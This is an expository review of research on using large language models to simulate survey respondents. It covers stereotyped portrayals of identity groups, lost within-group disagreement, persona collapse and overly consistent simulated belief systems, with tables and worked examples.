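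*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) illustrates how much a model's description of a person can depend on which communities wrote its training text. Lin expects that a model trained only on English or traditional Chinese text would complete "Mao Zedong was" more negatively than one trained only on simplified Chinese text, if neither had any later training to make it neutral.

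If the explanation is right, misportrayal should be worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than insiders do. Wang and colleagues suggest that this fits their three clearest cases. White Americans seldom mention being White, because they treat it as the norm, but other people do mention it. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are few, and other people often discuss them. However, the researchers proposed this after seeing the results, and they did not count how often insiders and outsiders use the labels in the training text.

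They ran one experiment that bears on the explanation. If the label is the problem, a name should help, because text often appears with its author's name. They replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre and "a White woman" with names such as Emily Miller, using two names for each combination of Black or White and man or woman. For Black men and Black women, the names often moved the answers closer to those of insiders, though not all the way, and there were exceptions such as Black men on Llama-2. The names helped less for White men and White women.

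The results for Black names support the explanation, but those for White names are harder to reconcile with it. If "White" leads models to draw on outsiders' text because White people rarely call themselves White, then removing the word should help White personas at least as much as Black ones. The two prompts also differed in more than the label, since the one with names told the model to speak exactly like the named person. And a name can't show that someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so the experiment could not cover two of the three identities that the models misportrayed most consistently. A stronger test would train a model on text labeled with its authors' identities, and Wang and colleagues expressly make no claim about such models.

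### How people of different races describe themselves

The three later studies below use newer models, but none asked outsiders to imitate a group. So they can show how far simulations depart from people's own answers, but not whether outsiders would have made the same mistakes.

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, compared self-descriptions by race. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, including "Please describe yourself" and "Please describe your average day", and collected 756 texts. The survey did not mention AI or draw attention to race. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5) then answered in the role of each participant, using four versions of the persona. The shortest gave only race, and the longest also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 texts, the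 last of them generated in May 2025.

The researchers looked for the words that best distinguished each set of texts. For simulated participants, these included "resilience", "vibrant" and "atlanta" for Black people, "ancestors" and "wisdom" for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and "heritage" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) for Hispanic people. The real participants' most distinctive words were much the same for every race: "people", "work", "like", "life". Simulated White participants also had mostly ordinary words, such as "town" and "hiking". The emphasis on race persisted when the model received the full profile.

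The simulated participants' texts were also more positive than those of real people. On an automatic measure of positive sentiment, texts by simulated Hispanic participants averaged 0.81 and those by real ones 0.48. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) found a similar combination in personas for software design, which are descriptions of imaginary users. Readers judged ten AI-generated personas to be clearer and more informative than ten invented by specialists in human-computer interaction, but also more positive and more stereotypical.

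The comparison in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues is somewhat uneven. The prompt told the model its character's race just before asking for a self-description, while the survey gave people no such cue. Some participants might have written about their heritage if the question had opened by naming it. This objection is weaker for the full profile, where the model also had an occupation and a relationship to write about and still favoured race. The paper also states that participants had to write at least 500 words per question in a survey of up to 30 minutes. That would mean writing 3,000 words at 100 words a minute, so one of these figures is probably wrong. If the answers were in fact short, participants had less room for detail of any kind.

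### How models rate groups

A simulated person may also have to give an opinion of other groups. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can replace people in research on stereotypes. It compared the responses of 193 human annotators and five open-source models to 50 groups defined by several traits at once, such as Black, gay or transgender women and White heterosexual men.

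The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than the annotators did, and historically privileged groups more positively. The average Wasserstein distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32, which the researchers took from differences between traits within the human ratings. They also calculated a ratio to test whether each model was about equally faithful for different groups. All five models fell below their four-fifths threshold on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status.

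These results are compatible with the cheerful self-descriptions because the tasks differ. A model can write warmly in the voice of a Hispanic woman and still give her group a low rating when asked about it from an outside perspective. The models rated marginalised groups lower than the annotators did, even though the annotators were themselves outsiders to most of the 50 groups. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' models described some groups' lives as harder than outsiders did.

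### Who likes which music

Both kinds of text encourage a model to talk about identity, which a yes-or-no question about music does not. Answers to such questions can also be compared with a large survey. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, used a 2012 American survey in which 9,249 people said whether they liked each of 17 genres. Each persona included the respondent's age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in a city. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times for every respondent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each, which produced 554,940 simulated respondents.

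The researchers estimated how much more likely women were than men, and White people than others, to like a genre when their other characteristics were equal. The table gives these gaps in percentage points. A positive number means that women, or White people, were more likely to like the genre.

| Genre | Gap in the survey | Gap in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *Women compared with men* | | |
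| Broadway musicals | +10.7 | +56.0 |
| Pop | +8.3 | +41.1 |
| Classical | +3.2 | +15.7 |
| Country | +5.4 | +0.8 |
| Hip-hop | +1.5 | −1.6 |
| *White people compared with others* | | |
| Bluegrass | +12.2 | +49.9 |
| Folk | +9.9 | +48.3 |
| Hip-hop | −11.0 | −43.0 |
| Reggae | −3.9 | −40.4 |
| Pop | +7.5 | −16.5 |
| Gospel | −12.9 | −6.1 |

Most of the errors exaggerated a familiar association. Women in the survey liked Broadway musicals more than men did, but the simulated gap was five times as large. Where the survey contradicted a stereotype, as with women liking country music more than men did, the simulations nearly erased the difference. Gospel was an exception, since the simulations understated how much more popular it is among people who are not White.

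In the audit of Lithuanian employees described earlier, by contrast, models got the size of group differences about right. A likely reason is that people write a great deal about what sort of person listens to reggae and very little about how managers fill in questionnaires. Ma and colleagues offer a related conjecture, that online text is full of statements that opera is for the elite and hip-hop is for the young but contains little representative data on what people listen to. In the survey, for instance, income had almost no relation to liking classical music, but it had a clear one in the simulations. Like Wang and colleagues' explanation, this conjecture holds that the model learns what people say about a group instead of what the group does. Ma and colleagues note that their design can't show which mechanism is responsible.

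The simulated respondents also liked far more genres than real respondents did, averaging between 40% and 46% of the genres, depending on the model, compared with 24% in the survey. The simulations also failed to reproduce which tastes go together. Across the 136 pairs of genres, the strength of association in the simulations was almost unrelated to its strength in the survey, with a correlation of 0.06.

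Ma and colleagues tested whether simulations are worst for people who appear least in online text by measuring how far each respondent's set of liked genres lay from the simulated set. Across all genres, the simulations were slightly less accurate for White, wealthier and more educated respondents than for others, and slightly less accurate for women than for men. For popular genres alone, they were more accurate for White respondents. Together with the 23 of 24 comparisons for the White person in the 2023 experiment, this suggests that misportrayal is not confined to minorities, although it may harm them more.

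### Is it a mistake to name the identity at all?

A more basic objection is that telling a model to answer as "a Black woman" assumes that race and gender are what matter about the speaker. The answers then present differences between groups as fixed and inborn, which philosophers call *essentialising* an identity. Lin counts this among six fallacies in treating models as replacements for human participants.

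In one example from Wang and colleagues, a friend announces a move to another planet and asks for advice. GPT-4 opened its replies with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" when it answered as a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" or "Hey mate" when it answered as a White man, though nothing in the question called for these greetings.

Some researchers name identities in prompts only to get a wider range of ideas. Wang and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. For each type of description, they generated 33 answers from each of three personas and measured how many distinct ideas the 99 answers contained. Besides race, gender, age and disability, they tried political leanings, personality types, star signs and short descriptions of ordinary people, such as the owner of a cat named George. Every model could reach its widest range of ideas without the demographic labels. The short descriptions usually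 did best, though one of the three measures overstated their range because the answers repeated details from the descriptions.

Some questions, however, do depend on identity. Nobody can say what it is like to be non-binary in America without speaking as a non-binary person, and groups differ on healthcare and immigration in ways that pollsters have good reason to study. Leaving out the identity label doesn't make a model neutral either, because models have a default perspective. Wang and colleagues accept this, and distinguish between questions that have no answer apart from the identity and questions to which the identity is relevant but not essential.

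A survey, however, records a respondent's race alongside her answer, so the analyst can find that race made no difference. A persona, by contrast, gives the model the race first, and the model bases its answer on it. The participants in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could choose whether to write about their race, and they mostly wrote about work, family and other people.

Wang and colleagues think that substitutes for group members do the most harm on questions where identity matters most, because the answers get their authority from lived experience. They point to autism, where relatives and carers have often spoken for autistic people and pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people asked for accommodation and less stigma. In disability research, blindfolded sighted people have stood in for blind people, but they did not move through the world as blind people do.

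Ruth's identity has only some bearing on her answer about the wind farm. Her age, party and rural home may all affect it, but so may the ridge and the neighbour's story about poisoned wells, neither of which is included in a demographic label.

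## How much disagreement within a group survives?

When a simulation gave Ruth and her four neighbours the same rating, it got the group's average right but lost their disagreement. Comparing the variance of the simulated and real answers would reveal this loss, but *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024) points out that few studies make this comparison.

Checking the variance isn't always enough, because it has two parts:

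total variance = variance between profiles + variance within profiles

A profile is the set of facts in a persona. Variance between profiles comes from differences in their average answers, and variance within profiles comes from disagreement among people who share a profile. Suppose half of a county's residents are rural Republicans, half are urban Democrats, and each resident rates a wind farm from 0 to 10.

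| | Rural Republicans | Urban Democrats | Variance between | Variance within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | half say 2, half say 6 | half say 4, half say 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Typical-answer simulation | all say 4 | all say 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exaggerating simulation | all say 3 | all say 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Both simulations have the right overall average of 5. In the exaggerating one, members of the same group never disagree, and the gap between the groups is twice its real size. That simulation would still pass a check of overall average and variance, because it has 80% of the real variance.

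### Early evidence from American voters

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found both problems in ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and had the model rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each person felt towards groups such as immigrants, Muslims and conservatives.

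Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the real one, which is a lenient test because people's ratings vary widely. The simulated ratings varied less than the real ones, especially for ratings of racial and religious groups. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and errors of this kind for partisans reached 10 to 20 points.

When simulated answers vary too little, researchers who rely on them can plan studies with too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to detect a change since 2012 in the gap between how warmly partisans rate their own side and the other. The standard deviation of this gap was 31.4 points in the survey and 16.1 in the simulation, which also overstated the change. Based on the simulation, 33 people would be enough, but based on the survey, the researcher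 would need almost ten times as many.

### A simulated counterpart for each European

*Answering the persona, not the person*, by Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès, tests newer models and separates the two parts of the variance. They drew 500 people from each of the 28 countries in the European Social Survey, 14,000 in total. Each persona listed 31 facts about one person: their country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and their answers to 21 questions about values, such as the importance of following rules or caring for nature.

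Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each answered 15 attitude questions in the role of every person, about trust, politics, immigration, income differences, authority, climate change, religion and life satisfaction. Each question was a separate request, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The real people had answered the same questions, so each simulated answer could be compared with a real one.

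Suchecki and Florès then used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 facts, separately for the real people and for each model. R² is the share of the variance that the regression predicts among people left out of the fitting. Because the simulated answers varied less overall, they converted the result into units of human variance:

variance explained by the persona = R² × (variance of simulated answers / variance of human answers)

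The table gives averages over the 15 questions.

| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left over | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Correlation with the average for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The persona explained about three times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in the real people's, and more than twice as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*. Gemini resembles the exaggerating simulation of the county, because its total variance is close to the real people's but most of it comes from the persona. On the question of whether most people can be trusted, the persona alone produced more variance in Gemini's answers than the real people's answers had in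 total.

The leftover variance is the best estimate of how much respondents with the same profile disagree. Gemini's was about a third of the human amount, and GPT-5-mini's was less than a fifth.

Much of the variation that GPT-5-mini kept was random. The researchers asked it the same questions three times for 1,000 of the personas, and 70.5% of the pairs of answers were identical. Repetition produced a variance of 0.098, which is 12% of the variance the regression left unexplained in the human answers, but about two-thirds of what it left unexplained in the model's. This random variation can't replace real disagreement, because a person with an unusual opinion will usually still hold it next week, while a random departure from the typical answer disappears when the model runs again. Subtracting the random part leaves about 0.05, or 6% of the unexplained human variance. This figure is rough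 because the two quantities come from different samples, and part of the remainder may reflect combinations of facts that the regression missed.

Some of the remaining variation in people's answers is also error, a problem covered in a later section. The researchers calculate that error would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in answers to a typical question to account for the whole gap between people and GPT-5-mini.

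The temperature setting explains part of Gemini's result. The researchers set it to 0, which makes the program take the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 for some persona will therefore output "yes" every time. However, GPT-5-mini's tokens were drawn at random, and its answers preserved even less of the disagreement.

### Why averages can look right

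Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the averages that the regression estimated for their profiles. The simulated answers correlated more strongly with those averages than the real answers did, but only weakly with the answers of the people they were meant to represent. Suchecki and Florès therefore compare the model to a judge who uses a few facts about a person to guess what they would say, rather than to a respondent drawn from the population.

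Such guesses can still give a good average, because those that are too high cancel those that are too low. *SocioBench* (2025), a test built from more than 480,000 respondent records from over 30 countries, also found that models are only 30–40% accurate when simulating individuals.

The models also often got the typical answer wrong. From the same 31 facts, the regression predicted individuals better than either model did, although it had the advantage of being fitted to real answers to the same questions. The reported correlations also imply that only about half of the variation produced by the persona followed the pattern found among real people, and that the rest came from the models giving facts an influence they don't have.

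The simulated averages were also off, typically by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. When asked how interested they were in politics, 33% of the real people chose "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's simulated people and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. One in five real people said they were not at all interested, but only one in a thousand simulated people did.

Researchers disagree about whether such errors have a consistent direction. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025) found a strong bias and little variance on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed at random from topic to topic, a pattern they call *machine bias*. A simulated public might resemble young city-dwellers on immigration and elderly farmers on taxes. A pollster could correct for a model that always sounded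 like one part of society, such as young graduates, but if the bias changes with the topic, a correction learned on one topic may fail on the next.

The European results fit this account only in part. Gemini and GPT-5-mini erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, mostly towards more political engagement, more concern about the climate and less deference to authority, which looks like a stable social bias. But Gemini's simulated people were too distrustful of others by about half a standard deviation, while GPT-5-mini's were too trusting by about as much. Gemini's answers also varied more than the real ones on six questions.

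### Which facts the models rely on

Suchecki and Florès also divided the explained variance among the 31 facts by measuring how much each one improved the prediction when added to different combinations of the others.

| Share of the explained variance | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 32% | 14% | 9% |
| Personal circumstances | 31% | 33% | 21% |
| Values | 37% | 53% | 70% |

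The models relied most on values whose wording was close to the question's. When the question was whether governments should reduce income differences, how much a person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 48% in Gemini's, but 14% among real people. For real people, the country mattered most. Living in Portugal, for example, may shape a person's view of income differences, even though the country's name does not resemble the wording of the question.

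A similar shortcut could mislead the pollster about Ruth. If her persona lists caring for nature as very important to her, a model may predict that she supports wind power. But she might oppose the turbines because she cares about nature and wants to protect the ridge.

The prompts may have strengthened this tendency. The researchers always listed the values last, just before the question, and did not try another order. They also told the model to play a "consumer", an odd role for questions about politics and religion.

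To test whether these facts drove the answers, the researchers took 1,000 personas and hid the three most influential facts for each question from GPT-5-mini. They deleted the lines in one version and replaced the values with "not recorded" in the other. The explained variance fell by about half in both, from 0.427 to 0.230 and 0.219, so shortening the prompt was not the main cause of the drop.

The answers became more uniform when the most useful facts were missing, with the share of personas giving the most common answer rising from 45% to 55%. The model also relied more on the facts that remained. In an earlier run that removed only the most influential fact, the second most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

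When income, health and main activity were removed from the persona, it explained only about a tenth as much of the variance in answers about life satisfaction. But it explained more of the variance in answers about admitting immigrants of a different ethnic group, because a liking for new experiences became the main influence on those answers.

Suchecki and Florès think the most important consequence is that nothing in the answers reveals the missing information. But the prompt required exactly one of the listed options and no explanation, so the model could not express doubt about a single answer. A test that offered "don't know" would be fairer.

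Relying on the same few values for many questions should also make the answers to those questions move together. The researchers measured this by counting the effective dimensions of the answers. For k questions, the count is

effective dimensions = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average squared correlation between two questions)

Answers to 15 questions have 15 dimensions if they are unrelated and one if they always move together. The real people's answers had 9.67 dimensions, Gemini's had 5.03 and GPT-5-mini's had 5.31. These figures correspond to a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for the real people and just under 0.40 for the models.

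### Persona collapse

In the European study, differences between personas had too much influence on the answers, but they can also have too little. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *persona collapse* for cases where a model receives many different personas and the differences that should follow from them disappear.

The researchers created 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and country to hobbies, and had eight models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as each persona. They compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 Americans. They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measured three properties.

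- *Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby.
- *Uniformity* shows whether the points form clumps. A value of 0.5 means that they are scattered at random, and 1 means tight clumps.
- *Complexity* estimates in how many independent ways neighbouring points differ.

Real people scored 0.57 on uniformity and 14.4 on complexity. In seven of the eight models, the simulated people clustered more tightly than real people. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, with a similar simulated person for 80% of the real ones, but its complexity was only 7.3. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model designed for role-play, had a complexity of 22.3 but a coverage of just 6%, so its characters varied a great deal but rarely in the way real people do. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped.

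Unlike the European comparison, this one isn't matched. The personas came from many countries and included unusual combinations of attributes, so even a perfect simulation of them might not cover a sample of Americans. Xiao and colleagues reply that a sample of the whole world would be even harder to cover. Better evidence comes from a test that gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the 2,058 Americans themselves. Its answers still split into separate clusters.

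Models that followed their personas faithfully still had this problem. Some personas specified a high or low level of a trait, such as extraversion. Every model that reproduced these levels closely separated the high and low groups by more than six standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between human groups, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, but that comparison is too harsh because people classed as high and low on a trait differ by definition. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of real people are about four standard deviations apart by the same measure. The most faithful models still exceeded this, with gaps of 7.7 to 13.7.

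When models answered 131 moral dilemmas as different personas, the persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. Qwen3-4B gave all 1,144 personas the same rating on 17 of the dilemmas. The researchers had no human answers to these dilemmas, so they can't show how much people with different politics would have disagreed. Most of the models were also fairly small, and none was a leading commercial system.

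### The case for comparing broad segments

A pollster may only want to know whether rural Republicans are less keen on wind farms than urban Democrats, and may not need Ruth's own answer or even the disagreement among people like her. Suchecki and Florès consider simulations suitable for comparing such broad segments, testing question wording and exploring the likely direction of a result. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) likewise recommends using simulations to complement human data, for example to pilot large policy changes.

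The best argument for using models to compare segments is that some errors cancel. If a model overstates support for wind farms by ten points in every segment, the difference between two segments is still correct. Individual quirks also matter little in a large segment, because they average out. On life satisfaction, GPT-5-mini's average was almost exactly right, and its answers correlated at 0.84 with the average for the profile.

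Suchecki and Florès cite a study by Maier and colleagues, from a project between PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, that covered 57 surveys about personal-care products. The models answered in free text, and a program converted the answers into ratings. The models' ranking of the products by how likely people were to buy them was about 90% as reliable as a repeat of the human survey.

Comparing segments doesn't remove errors that differ between them, such as stereotypes. On trust in other people, Gemini made the differences between profiles about twice their real size. On interest in politics, both models shrank the differences to less than 30% of their real size.

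Simulations can even get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how ratings varied with characteristics such as age, education and party, in both the survey and the simulation. The two estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those they had opposite signs. The estimates matched best for ideology and party and much worse for the other characteristics, so comparing simulated Republicans with simulated Democrats is safer than comparing simulated age groups. These figures come from a much older model and may not hold for current ones.

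Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, though he and Suchecki state that it had no role in the study. The findings about individuals go against the company's commercial interest, but the recommendation about segments favors it. The study also didn't check how often the models rank real segments in the right order, which would have tested the recommendation directly.

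## Are simulated people too consistent in their beliefs?

Ruth votes Republican and opposes the wind farm. She might also want higher taxes on the rich and stricter rules for banks. A pollster who knows only her party would not guess this combination, and a language model may never produce it. *Constraint* is how well a person's position on one issue predicts their positions on others. If a simulated public has too much of it, the pollster will see two camps that follow party lines in a county where many people hold mixed views.

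The American political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens' opinions are only loosely connected. In his account, people who follow politics closely adopt their party's positions as a package, while everyone else forms opinions issue by issue. In 2008, Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman described Americans who had sorted themselves into parties without becoming ideologically consistent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) draws on Converse's account to diagnose problems in simulated surveys.

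Christopher Achen in 1975, and Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder in 2008, replied that measurement error makes people's opinions look less stable in surveys than they are. Someone with a firm view may answer the same question differently the second time because they misread it or hesitate between "agree" and "somewhat agree". Such errors also weaken the correlations between answers on different issues.

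### A county with two parties

A small model shows how party loyalty, dissent and error affect these correlations. Suppose half of a county's voters belong to each of two parties, which take opposite sides on every issue. Each voter follows the party line on each issue with probability p, whatever they do on the other issues. Score an answer as +1 if it matches the first party's line and −1 if it matches the second's. Members of the first party then average 2p − 1 on every issue, and members of the second average −(2p − 1). Only party connects one issue with another, so the correlation between any two issues is

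correlation = (2p − 1)²

If voters follow the line 70% of the time, the correlation is 0.4² = 0.16. If they follow it 90% of the time, it is 0.8² = 0.64, so a moderate rise in loyalty quadruples the correlation. Party also explains (2p − 1)² of the variance in the answers to each question, so this share rises from 16% to 64% as well.

Now suppose the pollster asks the same voters the same questions a week later. *Retest reliability* is the correlation between people's answers to one question on two occasions. If dissent is stable, a voter who broke with her party over the wind farm does so again, and the reliability is 1. If voters instead decide afresh each time, with a 70% chance of following the party line, their two answers are related only through party. The reliability is then 0.16, and 42% of voters change sides (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The correlation between issues is 0.16 in both cases,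 so the pollster has to ask twice to distinguish them.

The same arithmetic explains the reply to Converse. Suppose voters follow the party line 90% of the time and never change their minds, but a random quarter of their answers are wrong each time they are asked. These errors reduce the correlation between an answer and the opinion behind it from 1 to 0.5 (1 − 2 × 0.25). The correlation between two issues then falls from 0.64 to 0.16 (0.64 × 0.5²), and the reliability falls from 1 to 0.25 (0.5²). A researcher who knows the reliability can divide by it to recover the original correlation (0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64).

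| Voters | Correlation between issues | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the line 70% of the time, stable dissent | 0.16 | 1 |
| Follow the line 70% of the time, random dissent | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Follow the line 90% of the time, a quarter of answers wrong | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Follow the line 90% of the time, stable dissent | 0.64 | 1 |

### How constrained simulated publics are

In the preprint *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions, using two measures of constraint.

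One is the share of the variance that the *first principal component* explains, which is the weighted sum of all the answers that captures the most variation among respondents. If all 52 questions were correlated as in the imaginary county, this component would explain about 18% of the variance at p = 0.7 and 65% at p = 0.9.

The other measure, *effective dependence*, uses the determinant of the table of correlations. For two questions with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², which is 0.97 for a correlation of 0.16 and 0.59 for 0.64. With more questions, the determinant is 1 if all are uncorrelated and 0 if the answers to some exactly determine the answer to another. The measure therefore also reflects connections outside the main scale.

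Across the models, simulated respondents were substantially more constrained than real ones. When Barrie and Cerina removed the influence of the traits listed in the persona, constraint fell far more in the simulations than among people. In the imaginary county it would disappear completely, because members of the same party have nothing else in common. The simulations were closer to this extreme than real Americans were. They also overemphasised the main dimension of disagreement and lacked secondary ones. A secondary dimension might separate people who agree about taxes but disagree about abortion.

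Bang and colleagues measured how much more consistent simulated people's beliefs are than real people's. They used the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey about federal spending, and an online survey of 622 people about climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. For each respondent, they gave a model a persona with the person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Depending on the model and survey, the models' answers about unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's answers, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. When the researchers compared two samples of real people in the same way, these ratios were between 0.98 and 1.20.

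The table shows the results for the 622-person survey, the only one used to test all three models. A value of 1 would match the real respondents.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variance explained by party | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

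OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced of the three models, was the furthest from people on every measure. However, it answered all 14 questions in a single reply, while the other two answered each question separately. The single reply is arguably more realistic, since people also fill in a questionnaire with their earlier answers in mind. But a model that can see its earlier answers may make later ones consistent with them, so we can't safely conclude that more capable models are more constrained. Seeing earlier answers can't be the whole cause of the excess, since Qwen and Gemma showed it without seeing theirs. So did the models in *Answering the persona, not the person*, whose separate answers spanned only about half as many dimensions as people's. The blurred traits in the audit of Lithuanian employees by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that the problem is not confined to politics.

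Errors in people's answers explain at most part of the gap. These errors lower the correlations between their answers, so a simulation that answers more steadily will look too constrained even if its opinions are connected in the right way. GPT-6.1 Sol answered more steadily, with a retest reliability 1.38 times the human value. Dividing its correlations by 1.38, as in the county example, still leaves them more than three times too large. Gemma was about as reliable as people, so the correction changes little. Qwen was less reliable, so the correction makes its excess larger.

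Most respondents to the same survey answered again after ten days, which provides some evidence on the dispute over Converse. Retest reliability was 0.65 for strong partisans and 0.75 for independents. People with weak party ties gave answers at least as steady as those of committed partisans, which suggests that they had real opinions. But weak partisanship is only a rough sign of low interest in politics, and none of the three surveys measured that interest.

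### Adding dissent that lasts

Researchers often try to make simulated opinions less consistent by raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid stereotypes or adding backstories. On Qwen, Bang and colleagues found that these methods worked mainly by making the answers more random. Between the two waves of the survey, real people crossed the midpoint of the scale on 8.1% of questions, while people simulated with these methods crossed it on 14.9% to 18.1%. A pollster who surveyed the simulated people twice would mistake this randomness for a change in opinion.

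*Sharpening* the model's probabilities makes answers steadier but brings back the original problem. It raises each answer's probability to a power and rescales the results, which makes the most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model gives every party member a 70% chance of following the party line on every issue. Its simulated public has the right correlation, 0.16, but a reliability of only 0.16. At the setting Bang and colleagues chose for their own method, sharpening turns 70% into 99.6%. Everyone now answers steadily, but nearly everyone follows the party line, and the correlation rises to 0.99. Getting both figures right requires lasting differences between members of the same party.

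Bang and colleagues therefore add *latent predispositions*, or hidden leanings, to each persona:

- a level of interest in politics
- ratings of how important six values are to the person, such as tradition, security and fairness
- a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics.

One of their personas was a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. His description placed him noticeably further right on taxes, and noticeably further left on banks, than people who shared his general politics. Following Converse, the researchers link such deviations to interest in politics. The most interested quarter of personas have no stated deviations, the middle group deviates on about half the issues, and the least interested 40% deviate on about four in five.

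The researchers draw these leanings at random once for each persona, so the dissent persists when the pollster asks again. They then sharpen the answers and adjust the share choosing each option within each party to match survey tables, which give party totals rather than individual answers.

To compare the method with six other kinds of persona, they adjusted each to 90% of human retest reliability, so that no method could score well just by answering at random. The next table gives the correlation error, which measures how far the simulated correlations are from the human ones across all pairs of questions. Lower is better, and the values are comparable only within a survey.

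| Survey and model | Another human sample | Latent predispositions | Best other persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy areas, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Five policy areas, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

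The method did best in all six comparisons, though its lead in the last was small enough to be due to chance. It removed between about a fifth and two-thirds of the best alternative's excess error.

In further tests, replacing the leanings with hobbies and routines removed most of the benefit, so a longer persona was not enough. Linking dissent to interest in politics made the answers steadier but slightly increased the correlation error on the five-area survey. The improvement therefore came mainly from the lasting deviations, and less from the link to political interest, which is the part of the method that follows Converse most closely.

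The researchers also tried shifting Qwen's answer probabilities with a formula instead of describing the leanings in the prompt. This worked nearly as well, with an error of 1.74 compared with 1.65 when the prompt described the leanings. Most of the gain on Qwen therefore did not depend on the model interpreting what it means to dissent from a party. The formula hardly helped on Gemma, so Gemma's better pattern of answers did come from the model's processing of the descriptions.

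The method has several limits. The researcher must name every issue in advance, because stating deviations on climate, banks and infrastructure did not make answers about taxes or veterans' care any less consistent. Gemma's simulated people became too steady, crossing the midpoint on only 0.4% of questions. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each stated deviation to every question on the issue, which made answers within an issue twice as correlated as real people's answers. With that model, the method did better than the plain persona when the researchers adjusted the answers to match overall totals, but worse when they adjusted them to match each party's totals. All three surveys were American, and the method may not suit a country with many parties.

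Above all, the method gives the pollster no information about Ruth. One random draw might place her to the left of other Republicans on energy, and the next to their right. Bang and colleagues write that they match populations, not individual respondents.

### Simulated philosophers

Some of the opinions philosophers hold are closely connected. Among philosophers who share their views on PhilPeople, an online directory, those who believe that everything is physical tend to be atheists, with a correlation of about 0.52. But their disagreements don't follow a single scale. In the data that Shi and Haupt collected on 277 of them, the six main components explained only 22.4% of the variance across 100 questions, compared with 28% to 34% in the simulations.

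Shi and Haupt gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each philosopher's specialities, interests and doctoral training. On a typical question, the real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the simulated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the human variance, but gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 10 of the 100 questions. The researchers set the temperature to 0, which may explain some of the difference.

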